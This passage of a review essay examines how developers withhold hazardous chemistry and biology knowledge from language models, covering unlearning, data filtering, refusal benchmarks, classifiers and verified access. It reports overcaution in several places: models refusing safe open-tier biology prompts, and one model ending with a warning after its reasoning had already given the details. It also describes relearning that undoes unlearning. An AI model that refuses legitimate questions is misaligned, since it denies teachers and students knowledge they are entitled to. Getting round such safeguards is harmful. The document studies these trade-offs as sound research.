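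Accuracy on multiple-choice questions followed the same pattern, falling by 9.3 points on the forget set, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on the other topics, though this check covered only gradient ascent on Llama. Much of the damage was predictable from the texts alone, mainly from how similar the two sets were in meaning, vocabulary and length. For gradient ascent on Llama, the best predictor explained 82% of the variance in ρ on topics it was not trained on. A developer could use such a predictor to reject a risky forget set before unlearning anything. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also reports that performance drops most on the retain-set examples closest to the forget set in a model's activations, and its method trains on those examples more often to preserve performance on them.

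Standard tests can miss this damage. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that a model answered well before unlearning and badly afterwards. They excluded any question that the forget set could help answer. When they wrote questions around keywords from the forget set, 75.2% of the unlearned models' answers got the lowest score, 1 out of 10, usually because they were incomplete or gibberish. They then trained another model to search for failures on unrelated subjects, and the answers to up to 98.7% of the questions it found got the lowest score. The search kept only questions that had gone badly, so this figure doesn't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The failures were hard to repair, because when the researchers added these questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, new failures appeared.

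### Questions and documents that belong to both sets

Some questions don't clearly belong in either the forget set or the retain set. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the BLUR benchmark, give the example of a question about whether a widely used prescription drug is suitable for migraine. The drug's active ingredient is also a potential weapon, so a developer could reasonably put the question in either set.

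Most of Hu and colleagues' test questions are simpler. They take a model that has unlearned the Harry Potter books and ask it, in a single prompt, what Harry sees in a magic mirror and what a kingdom in another fantasy series is called. They then measure what share of the words in the original model's answer to the second question reappear, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. After gradient ascent, this share was 0.31 when they asked only the second question and 0.14 when they asked both. For a model that had unlearned facts about famous people, it fell from 0.25 to 0.09. They don't report the same comparison for the original models, so some of the drop may come from having to answer two questions at once. *RA²* (2026) describes a more natural version of the problem, in which an unlearned model can answer a harmless question but becomes unreliable when the prompt also cites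 or mentions something close to the removed subject.

Dang and colleagues put the name of a virus among the wrong options in MMLU questions. Hu and colleagues also ran a test like this, but chose from a long list of terms common in hazardous text. Accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7% for a model unlearned with RMU but hardly changed for gradient ascent and NPO. Dang and colleagues had ranked the methods in the opposite order, and the wider choice of terms may explain part of the disagreement.

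Two documents can also state the same fact. If a developer removes a newspaper's report of an earthquake, the model should still know about the earthquake from Wikipedia. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 120 invented professors and five documents in different styles. Each document described the same 60 professors and 12 others who appeared nowhere else. The researchers trained Llama 3-8B on all five documents, then tried to make it unlearn the first. Ideally, the model would forget only the 12 professors unique to that document. The table shows how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones, out of 100, and its average score on six general tests.

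| Model | Facts only in the removed document (lower is better) | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in one other document | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Trained without the first document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |

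Jeung and colleagues ran each of nine methods until the score for facts unique to the other documents fell below 70. The score for shared facts fell to between 33.5 and 74.0, and the stopping rule explains some of that loss. But the models retained many of the targeted facts, and no method got the score for those below 24.3. The general tests showed little sign of the damage.

The way training text groups facts also affects how well unlearning spares other facts. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned models on facts about invented people. Some models saw each fact in a separate training example, and others saw paragraphs that combined several facts, as a biography does. The researchers then unlearned some of the facts with increasing strength and recorded how fast the targeted and retained facts disappeared. Their score is 0.5 when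 both disappear at the same rate and higher when the targeted facts disappear faster. It was generally around 0.6 or above for facts learned separately. For facts from the same paragraph it was close to 0.5, with one exception, meaning that the retained facts disappeared about as quickly as the targeted ones. Giving each fact its own sentence within the paragraph helped substantially, and so did removing whole paragraphs.

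This is discouraging for chemistry, because a textbook may explain a danger and the precaution against it in the same passage. But the experiment covered only facts learned in fine-tuning, so the effect may differ for knowledge from pretraining. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri suggest writing training text so that facts likely to need removal are separate from everything else. A developer who knows those facts that early could filter them out, but the researchers note that removal requests often come after a model's release.

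### One concept with two uses

Kale and Harris designed ConceptGuard for the hardest kind of overlap, where one concept has both harmful and benign uses. They started with harmful answers that GPT-3.5 had written for a public safety dataset. GPT-5 identified the concept in each, and they kept only concepts with a plausible legitimate use. GPT-5 then wrote a benign question and answer about the same concept, similar in structure and length to the harmful one. Two graduate students checked samples of the work. Cybersecurity was the most common of the 68 concepts, with 302 of the 2,583 pairs.

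They tested Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on both halves of the pairs to ensure it had learned the harmful answers, then applied one of four unlearning methods. GPT-5.4 rated answers to the harmful questions for harmfulness and answers to the benign questions for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. Contextual separation is helpfulness minus harmfulness, averaged over all concepts and weighted by the number of questions for each. The table shows the results for Llama.

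| Treatment of Llama 3.1-8B | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Contextual separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| Both halves, then gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Both halves, then SimNPO | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Both halves, then UNDIAL | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Both halves, then RMU | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the benign half and refusals | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
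| Trained on the benign half only | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent made the model as harmless as the original but less helpful. Its separation (helpfulness minus harmfulness) was 0.22 − 0.08 = 0.14, the lowest of the four methods. RMU did better, at 0.52 − 0.21 = 0.31, but its answers to harmful questions were more than twice as harmful as the original model's. Refusal training scored 0.48 − 0.05 = 0.43, with helpfulness slightly below RMU's, which suggests some over-refusal. The model that never trained on the harmful half scored 0.67 − 0.05 = 0.62, twice RMU's separation.

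The last two models had an easier task, because they had no harmful fine-tuning to undo and started from a chat model that already gave few harmful answers. The score of 0.62 therefore shows that a model can be helpful on one use of a concept and harmless on the other, but it does not show that filtering pretraining data would achieve this. The helpfulness scores are also uncertain. The original Llama scored only 0.26 on benign questions, which is surprisingly low for a chat model. The judge may have given higher scores to answers in the style of GPT-5, which the other models were trained on, and Kale and Harris acknowledge that it may score text from its own family of models more highly.

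RMU's contextual separation rose from 0.26 on the smallest Qwen model to 0.53 on the largest. Part of this increase came from the models themselves, whose scores before any fine-tuning rose from 0.22 to 0.38. Gradient ascent's score stayed close to zero at all three sizes.

The results varied more between concepts and models than between methods. Chemical synthesis was among the three worst-separated concepts for SimNPO on the smallest Qwen model and for gradient ascent and UNDIAL on Llama. Automation was among the three best-separated for three of the methods on that Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. A developer who wants to know how a method will affect chemistry teachers therefore has to test it on chemistry with the model they plan to use.

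ConceptGuard excludes concepts that Kale and Harris consider inherently malicious, so it measures moderate harms such as fraud and disinformation, not catastrophic ones. They wrote the test questions from the answers used in training, so the results may not carry over to unfamiliar questions. The harmful and benign answers also came from different models, so a model could learn to tell them apart by style. Kale and Harris ran no relearning tests, so the scores don't show whether unlearning removed the harmful knowledge or hid it.

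### Changing only what benign questions don't use

Ronchetti tries to prevent collateral damage geometrically. A layer multiplies the incoming activations h by a weight matrix W. If unlearning changes W to W + D, the layer's output changes by Dh. To protect the model's answers to benign questions, the developer wants Dh to be zero whenever h comes from one of those questions.

Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning first runs many benign questions through the model and finds the directions that account for 95% of the squared size of their activations. Let V be a matrix whose columns are these directions, written as orthogonal unit vectors. The matrix P = I − VVᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, removes the part of any activation that lies along them. If unlearning would otherwise change the weights by D, the method changes them by DP instead. When an activation h is a combination of the benign directions,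 Ph = 0, so the weights' output for h doesn't change.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions and benign questions use only the first. P turns the activation (2, 5) into (0, 5), so the effect of the weight change can depend on the 5 but not on the 2. The unlearning would not affect a hazardous question with activation (2, 0). The method can therefore work only if hazardous questions use directions that benign ones don't. In the late layers that Ronchetti modified, the benign directions took up 8.0% of the dimensions on average. That leaves about 92% available for changes, but doesn't show that the hazardous knowledge is there.

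Ronchetti used ConceptGuard's benign questions to find the benign directions and applied gradient ascent to hazardous cybersecurity texts from WMDP. The table shows the results for four small open-weight models, with 519 ConceptGuard pairs held out for testing.

| Model | Harmful questions answered (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
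| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |

The method worked well on Qwen and slightly on Gemma. Ronchetti suggests that making hazardous text less likely pushes a model towards refusals it has already learned. SmolLM3 had learned almost no refusals and still answered nearly every harmful question. Qwen and Gemma kept nearly all of their hazardous knowledge, so the method suppressed answers rather than removing the knowledge. Only Granite lost much of that knowledge, and its MMLU score fell by 20 points.

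All four models still answered at least 99.8% of the benign questions, but this measure counts incorrect answers as well as correct ones. A comparison version of Qwen trained without the protection also showed no loss in benign compliance, so the experiment doesn't establish that the protection was needed.

In a relearning test on Qwen, 100 steps of training on other hazardous texts restored none of the protected model's lost accuracy, while the unprotected version regained half of its loss within 30 steps. But unlearning had lowered the protected model's accuracy only from about 49.3% to 48.2%, so there was hardly anything to relearn. Ronchetti acknowledges this and did not compare the method with RMU or NPO.

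### Wrong answers and refusals

A teacher who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but may not notice a fluent wrong answer. Yoon and colleagues expect removal to produce such answers, because even a model retrained without the material may guess when it lacks the evidence. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that standard tests accept false answers about people the model was made to forget if a retrained model would also give them. It suggests training the model to reply "I don't know", but Hu and colleagues warn that this reply may reveal what the developer removed.

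In Lee, Han and Yun's written-answer test, Qwen2.5-14B refused none of the benign virology questions after RMU, and 75.3% of its replies were wrong. Plain refusal training left slightly fewer correct answers (21.7%, compared with 24.7% after RMU), but only 30.1% of replies were wrong because the model refused nearly half of the questions. NPO did worst, with no refusals and only 5.4% of replies correct. Token Inoculation kept 93% of the original MMLU average, but the model still answered 40.4% of the virology questions wrongly.

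Which method harms honest users least therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. The difference may be small for a student checking a quiz answer but large for a teacher checking laboratory safety. The original model was wrong on 65.7% of the virology questions, so some of the benign refusals probably replaced wrong answers.

Over-refusal can deny people much harmless knowledge. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (2026) gives the example of a model that has unlearned Harry Potter and also refuses questions about *Fantastic Beasts*. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 biology prompts that a model should never refuse, to measure over-refusal separately from the refusal of dangerous requests.

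### When the definition of a hazard changes

A developer may later decide that a subject is more or less dangerous than it seemed. Such corrections are likely, because Marshall and colleagues describe the current boundary between risky and acceptable biology as a gradient rather than a line. The methods differ in how much work these corrections take.

| Method | To withhold something new | To restore something harmless |
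|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Pretrain again, or use unlearning | Train further on the deleted text |
| Unlearning | Run unlearning again | Go back to a saved copy of the original model |
| Refusal training or Token Inoculation | Fine-tune again with new examples | Fine-tune again with corrected examples |
| Steering by separate software | Add a condition | Change the condition or switch it off |

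A developer can correct filtering much more easily after deleting too much than after deleting too little. Maiwald and colleagues restored a protein model's predictions for less than $80. That low cost makes filtering weak against attackers, but it also helps a developer correct a mistake. EleutherAI's language models relearned much more slowly, but a developer would still have the deleted documents, which an attacker might struggle to collect.

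Filtering something new out of the training data is expensive because the developer has to pretrain the model again. EleutherAI pretrained each model on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as it used in its longest relearning run. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the relearning run cost about $50 in computing. At that rate, repeating the pretraining would cost roughly $90,000 for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the largest models cost far more. The developer could use unlearning instead, but the new restriction would be easier to undo than the original filter.

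Roland and colleagues' modules avoid some retraining because the developer can switch each one on or off after training, but they cover only subjects the developer chose beforehand. Changing a steering condition takes much less work because it needs no retraining. With closed weights, the developer could correct an unnecessary refusal of the chemistry teacher's question for every user on the same day.

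## Can the context of use be recognised, and who can vouch for it?

A provider that keeps its weights closed can lift a mistaken refusal within a day, but it still has to decide which requests to refuse. Every form of conditional suppression rests on three premises:

1. Harmful and legitimate requests differ in some way that a system can observe.
2. The system detects the difference.
3. The system acts on what it detects, answering one request and withholding an answer to the other.

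If any of these assumptions is false, the system will refuse the chemistry teacher, help the person with bad intent, or do both at different times. Removing the fact avoids relying on these assumptions when someone uses the model, but a developer who filters training data must still tell hazardous text from harmless text before training.

### Do harmful and legitimate requests differ?

Safety tests often use requests that are easy to recognise as harmful because the user announces a plan to hurt people. Sehwag (2026) points out in *Introducing DualChem* that many real questions have both legitimate and harmful applications, depending on the context. Sehwag's employer, the data company Scale AI, built the DualChem benchmark around such questions under a research agreement with a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Chemistry experts wrote 600 questions on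 subjects such as molecular design, purification and validation, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked them. Each question could plausibly come from a researcher or from someone planning harm.

Scale AI tested more than 30 models on the questions. They averaged about 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks alone and about 48% with a model's help. That help would be as useful to a person with bad intent as to a graduate student whose experiment keeps failing. But better answers don't necessarily mean better laboratory work. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which mid-2025 models gave novices no statistically significant overall advantage in a biology laboratory. However, so many people in both groups failed to finish the work that the trial could have missed a real effect.

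A question may be only weak evidence of the asker's intent. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request q comes from someone with bad intent are the odds for users in general multiplied by p(q | bad intent) / p(q | honest). Suppose one user in 10,000 has bad intent, and such users are 100 times as likely as others to ask a certain question. The odds are then about 1 to 100, so about 99% of the people who ask it are honest. If both groups are equally likely to ask it, the ratio is 1 and the question provides no evidence about intent.

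A provider can seldom infer a user's purpose from the text, but it can estimate how much damage an answer could do if misused. Most safeguards in use rely on this estimate, substituting the danger of a subject for the context of use.

### Can a model tell them apart?

Noticing that a subject is sensitive is easier than judging how dangerous a particular request is. Scale AI had models rate the severity of dual-use scenarios, using examples that experts had labelled benign or harmful. The ratings agreed only weakly with the experts' judgments and varied a lot from case to case. Sehwag concludes that models can flag surface-level sensitivity but cannot work out what makes a question dual-use. The experts may also disagree with one another about ambiguous questions, which would limit any model's performance, but Sehwag gives no figure for this.

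In an earlier chemistry experiment with an easier task, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*The Dual-use Dilemma in LLMs*, 2025) asked models how to make 633 restricted compounds and 633 legal ones, wording each request in five different ways. Safety was the share of requests about restricted compounds that a model blocked, and utility was the share of requests about legal compounds that it answered. The models of the time tended to do well on one measure at the expense of the other. Claude 3 scored 98.5% for safety and 34.4% for utility, while GPT-3.5 scored 45.2% and 94.2%. GPT-4o was in between, with 78.3% and 67.1%.

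Zhang and colleagues then trained Llama 2 with DPO on both kinds of request. When the training data contained only restricted compounds, the model learned to refuse most requests about legal ones too. Of the mixtures they tried, the one with about half as many legal compounds as restricted ones best balanced safety and utility. Their finished model scored 96.1% on safety and 63.7% on utility, compared with 94.6% and 48.6% for the original Llama 2.

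These scores are weak evidence that the model can recognise a context of use, because the right response depended only on the compound's legal status. The test also used the same compounds as the training data, with new wordings, so the model could succeed by memorising which names to refuse. The utility scores are uncertain too, because the scoring program counted any answer containing a word such as "toxic" or "hazardous" as a refusal. A full answer with a proper safety warning, which a chemistry teacher would want, would have counted against the model.

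BioTIER, a biology benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers more varied requests. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt needed approval by consensus after three rounds of review. The experts varied the tone, length and framing so that a model could not succeed by reacting to alarming words. Marshall and colleagues sorted the prompts into three tiers by how dangerous the requested information is.

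| Tier | Number of prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related biology | 144 | Everyone |

The open tier includes ordinary biology, but 10 of its 24 themes are close to the boundary because they cover general or widely known information about risky subjects. The benchmark gives each model two scores: the share of the 398 prompts in the restricted tiers that it refuses for an ordinary user, and the share of the 144 open prompts that it answers. The researchers ran every prompt ten times, and three smaller models voted on whether each reply contained what the user had asked for. A reply that gave the information along with a warning counted as an answer. The researchers did not check whether answers were correct, so the refusal score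 measures a model's policy rather than how much it would help an attacker.

In tests of 52 models between April and July 2026, the models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the restricted prompts. Most answered more than 98% of the open prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of restricted prompts but answered only 76.3% of the open ones, the lowest share of any model. The open prompts it refused were mostly close to the boundary. Anthropic's models were also more likely than other developers' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. If the same is true in chemistry, they would be more likely to refuse a teacher who asks why a reaction overheats.

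Even the most cautious models can fail to recognise a particular kind of danger. A single theme, which Marshall and colleagues keep anonymous, accounted for 42 to 45% of the restricted prompts that the four highest-scoring models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme.

Prompts in different risk tiers may also differ in wording, so a model might tell them apart by wording rather than by risk. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using 47 sets of three biology prompts. Within each set, the framing of the task stays the same and only the level of risk changes, from benign to borderline to dual-use. Another 15 prompts, which every model should refuse, check whether a model refuses anything at all.

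The *RefusalBench* results page ranks models by Youden's J, which is the share of should-refuse prompts a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. J is 1 for a model that refuses every should-refuse prompt and no benign ones, and 0 for one that refuses both kinds equally often. One model on the page has a J of 0.01 because it refuses almost nothing.

Models with similar J scores can make different kinds of mistakes, though, and the choice between them is important. On the BioTIER scores, the same formula gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a J of 0.964 − 0.237 = 0.73. Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same J in July, about 0.7, but it answered over a quarter of the restricted prompts and almost all of the open ones. A developer that worries mainly about catastrophe would prefer Sonnet's mistakes, while most biology students would prefer Gemini's.

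All these tests put questions to a model directly. But when a model works as an agent, the danger may become clear only partway through a task. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested agents on 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks with a hidden hazard.

### Does the system act on what it detects?

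In the DualChem tests, models often identified a question as potentially dual-use but still gave a substantive answer in most cases. Across the models, identifying risk was only weakly connected to refusing to answer.

Sehwag presents this as a failure of safeguards, which is only partly fair. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so a model that refused every question it flagged would also refuse graduate students. Answering may well be the right policy for many of these questions. But the result shows that a developer can't treat a model's awareness of a risk as protection against it.

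A warning may also come too late. In one case that Zhang and colleagues examined, DeepSeek-R1 ended with a warning after its visible reasoning had set out the details. In a biology study by Scale AI, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, refusals also seem to have done little to slow people, and non-experts with AI assistance outperformed trained experts on several benchmarks.

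Developers can strengthen the connection by giving the decision to a separate classifier, which blocks a request or reply regardless of what the model would do. They can also adjust this classifier after release without retraining the model. SecureBio detected such adjustments by repeating its tests, first for the BioTIER paper and later for its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). The table shows how the scores changed.

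| Model | Period in 2026 | Restricted prompts refused (%) | Open prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9 → 95.0 | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5 → 73.5 | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2 → 52.3 | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2 → 68.0 | Changed by about 2 points at most |
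| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 29 to November 5 | Stayed near 99 | 37.3 → 56.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5 → about 80 | Stayed between 97 and 99 |

In May, the model itself wrote all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals, but by July almost all of them were blocks by the surrounding system. Changes in such blocks also explain the results for Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. A developer's safety score published at release may therefore be too high or too low a few weeks later.

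Opus 5.5 showed more severe over-refusal than Marshall and colleagues had found in July. They described over-refusal as a problem for a minority of models, and every model they tested answered at least three quarters of the open prompts. In late October, Opus 5.5 answered little more than a third. One of the strictest systems was therefore refusing many prompts that SecureBio's experts consider safe for everyone. This does not mean that it refused most ordinary biology questions, because many of the prompts were deliberately written to lie near the boundary.

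A week later, Opus 5.5 answered 50% more prompts, while refusing restricted ones at almost the same rate. SecureBio links this to Anthropic's statement that it had continued to reduce false positives in its safety classifiers. Anthropic could therefore correct at least some of the over-refusal without weakening protection on the prompts tested. But SecureBio's tests do not cover deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards, and a looser classifier might stop fewer of those.

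### Stated and verified context

Better classifiers can improve detection and make a system act on it consistently, but when two people type the same question, the provider needs information beyond the question to tell their contexts of use apart.

A user can state the context of use in the prompt, for instance by writing "I teach chemistry". This helps the model pitch its answer at the right level, but it is weak evidence of honesty because anyone can type it. People with bad intent can make the same claim as often as teachers do, which keeps the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule close to 1. Framing a request in an academic tone may also make a harmless purpose seem more likely, but a dishonest user can easily imitate that tone.

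Verifying a context requires a check outside the conversation. A university can confirm that someone works in its laboratory, or a provider can review an application and sign a contract with an institution. The provider then attaches the result to the account, where the user can't edit it. Depending on the method, the provider could then supply the mark that Token Inoculation requires, switch off a steering condition, or serve a version of the model that includes the modules removed from the public version.

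Verifying who someone is gives only indirect evidence of what they intend. Marshall and colleagues list this limitation among the obstacles to verified access, along with shared credentials, forged identities, uneven institutional oversight and limited capacity for monitoring. A verified researcher could still intend harm or lend the account to someone who does.

Verification still gives a provider more assurance than a statement in a prompt, even though it doesn't prove intent. It lowers the odds that a given user is dangerous, since someone planning harm must first get through the check. It also makes users accountable, because the provider can trace requests to a known person and withdraw access. And it lets the provider review an account's requests together, which may reveal a harmful project that someone has split into harmless pieces.

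### Verified access in practice

Anthropic now uses this approach for its most capable public models. According to its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two are the same underlying model, so they have the same knowledge. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. An organisation's approved status determines which version it can use, so suppression is conditional and the most important part of the context is verified outside the prompt.

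A school is not a cybersecurity or biomedical organisation, but a teacher shouldn't need special access to ask textbook questions. In a scheme like BioTIER's, these questions belong in the open tier. Verified access is meant for the middle tier, and it can't make up for a public model that refuses too many open-tier questions.

Other checks are simpler. *BioSafe-Guard*, a classifier that flags dangerous protein-design requests, releases its weights only to individual verified researchers. Applicants must write from an institutional address and describe their intended use, and someone reviews every request by hand. The terms allow the developers to withdraw access, but they can't delete a copy from someone else's computer, so they rely on the original check and on the researcher keeping to the terms. A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can end access by closing the account.

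Where a model controls laboratory equipment, checks can also apply to actions. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review, recommends separating capability from permission. The model may propose an experiment, but other parts of the system check the user's identity, the chemicals in stock and a list of permitted actions before it runs. These checks give the operator evidence about the context of use that no prompt contains. They do not help when the user only wants an explanation and does the work elsewhere.

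Developers generally use verified access alongside other safeguards. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance research centre GovAI, groups current safeguards into five kinds. Filtering the pretraining data and training the model further after pretraining both change the model. Monitoring and access control apply while people use it. Evaluation before release helps developers decide on the conditions of release and design the other safeguards.

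Developers combine these in different ways. OpenAI used data filtering for its 2025 open-weight model, while Anthropic combines classifiers with separate access for approved organisations. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes xAI's Grok 4 as having narrow filters against biological and chemical weapons, and system prompt instructions covering radiological and nuclear weapons. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, lists data filtering and unlearning among the common types of mitigation.

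The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this layering defence-in-depth and explains that one safeguard may catch what another misses. If two safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous requests and fail independently, only 1% get past both. But safeguards often share a weakness. Nearly all models failed to recognise one theme in BioTIER, for example, and adding another safeguard with the same gap would not help.

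### Who is left out, and who draws the line

Verified access favours people whom an institution can vouch for. An independent researcher, a small company or a university in a country with little formal oversight may have a legitimate purpose but no accepted way to prove it. Broad refusals affect even more people. *Forbidden Science* (2025) was partly prompted by Anthropic's restriction on discussing any chemical methods that could help recycle plastic, on the grounds that the same chemicals might harm the environment.

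Supporters of verified access reply that the restricted tiers should be small. In Marshall and colleagues' scheme, most biology is open to everyone, and only a narrow part requires proof of identity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) likewise recommends stricter access controls for riskier tools and makes equitable access an explicit aim. These principles are sound, but they don't yet solve the practical problem. Marshall and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that nobody had systematically deployed institutional verification for AI biosecurity, although it existed in neighbouring fields.

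A related objection concerns who decides what belongs in each tier. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the methods developers use to withhold dangerous knowledge could also be used to suppress information for other reasons. This applies to removal as much as to conditional suppression. The paper notes that data filtering is the hardest of these methods to misuse, because it requires the resources to train a model from scratch, but also makes the most fundamental change to what a model knows. Someone who altered widely used public data could influence other developers' models without those developers noticing. With conditional suppression, at least some authorised users can see what the public version withholds, so they might notice an unjustified restriction.

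Independent measurement is a partial answer. SecureBio publishes its tiers and regularly updated scores for both kinds of mistake, which makes it harder for a developer to pass off broad refusal as safety. Developers have begun to report the results themselves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a refusal score of 64.6% for its model, the second highest of 13 models. But the scores measure agreement with SecureBio's boundary, not whether that boundary is right. The prompts are available only on request to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers, so the public can't examine most of the individual judgments. Several AI companies also helped pay for the benchmark, although Marshall and colleagues say that funders had no part in its design or analysis.

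Verified access also depends on closed weights, so it offers less protection when open-weight models give the same answers freely. In the BioTIER tests, the open-weight model that refused most often refused 47.1% of the restricted prompts. For 388 of the 398 prompts, at least one of the 52 models usually answered. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models lead open ones by about four months, and concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available.

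A closed-weight developer can reply that its safeguards cover the most capable models for as long as closed models keep their lead over open ones. Marshall and colleagues recommend a different method for each tier of material. They would filter the top tier, the most dangerous material, out of pretraining data and have models refuse requests for it, limit the middle tier to verified researchers under institutional oversight, and leave everything else open. Filtering the top tier could also help with open-weight models, but limiting the middle tier to verified researchers could not.
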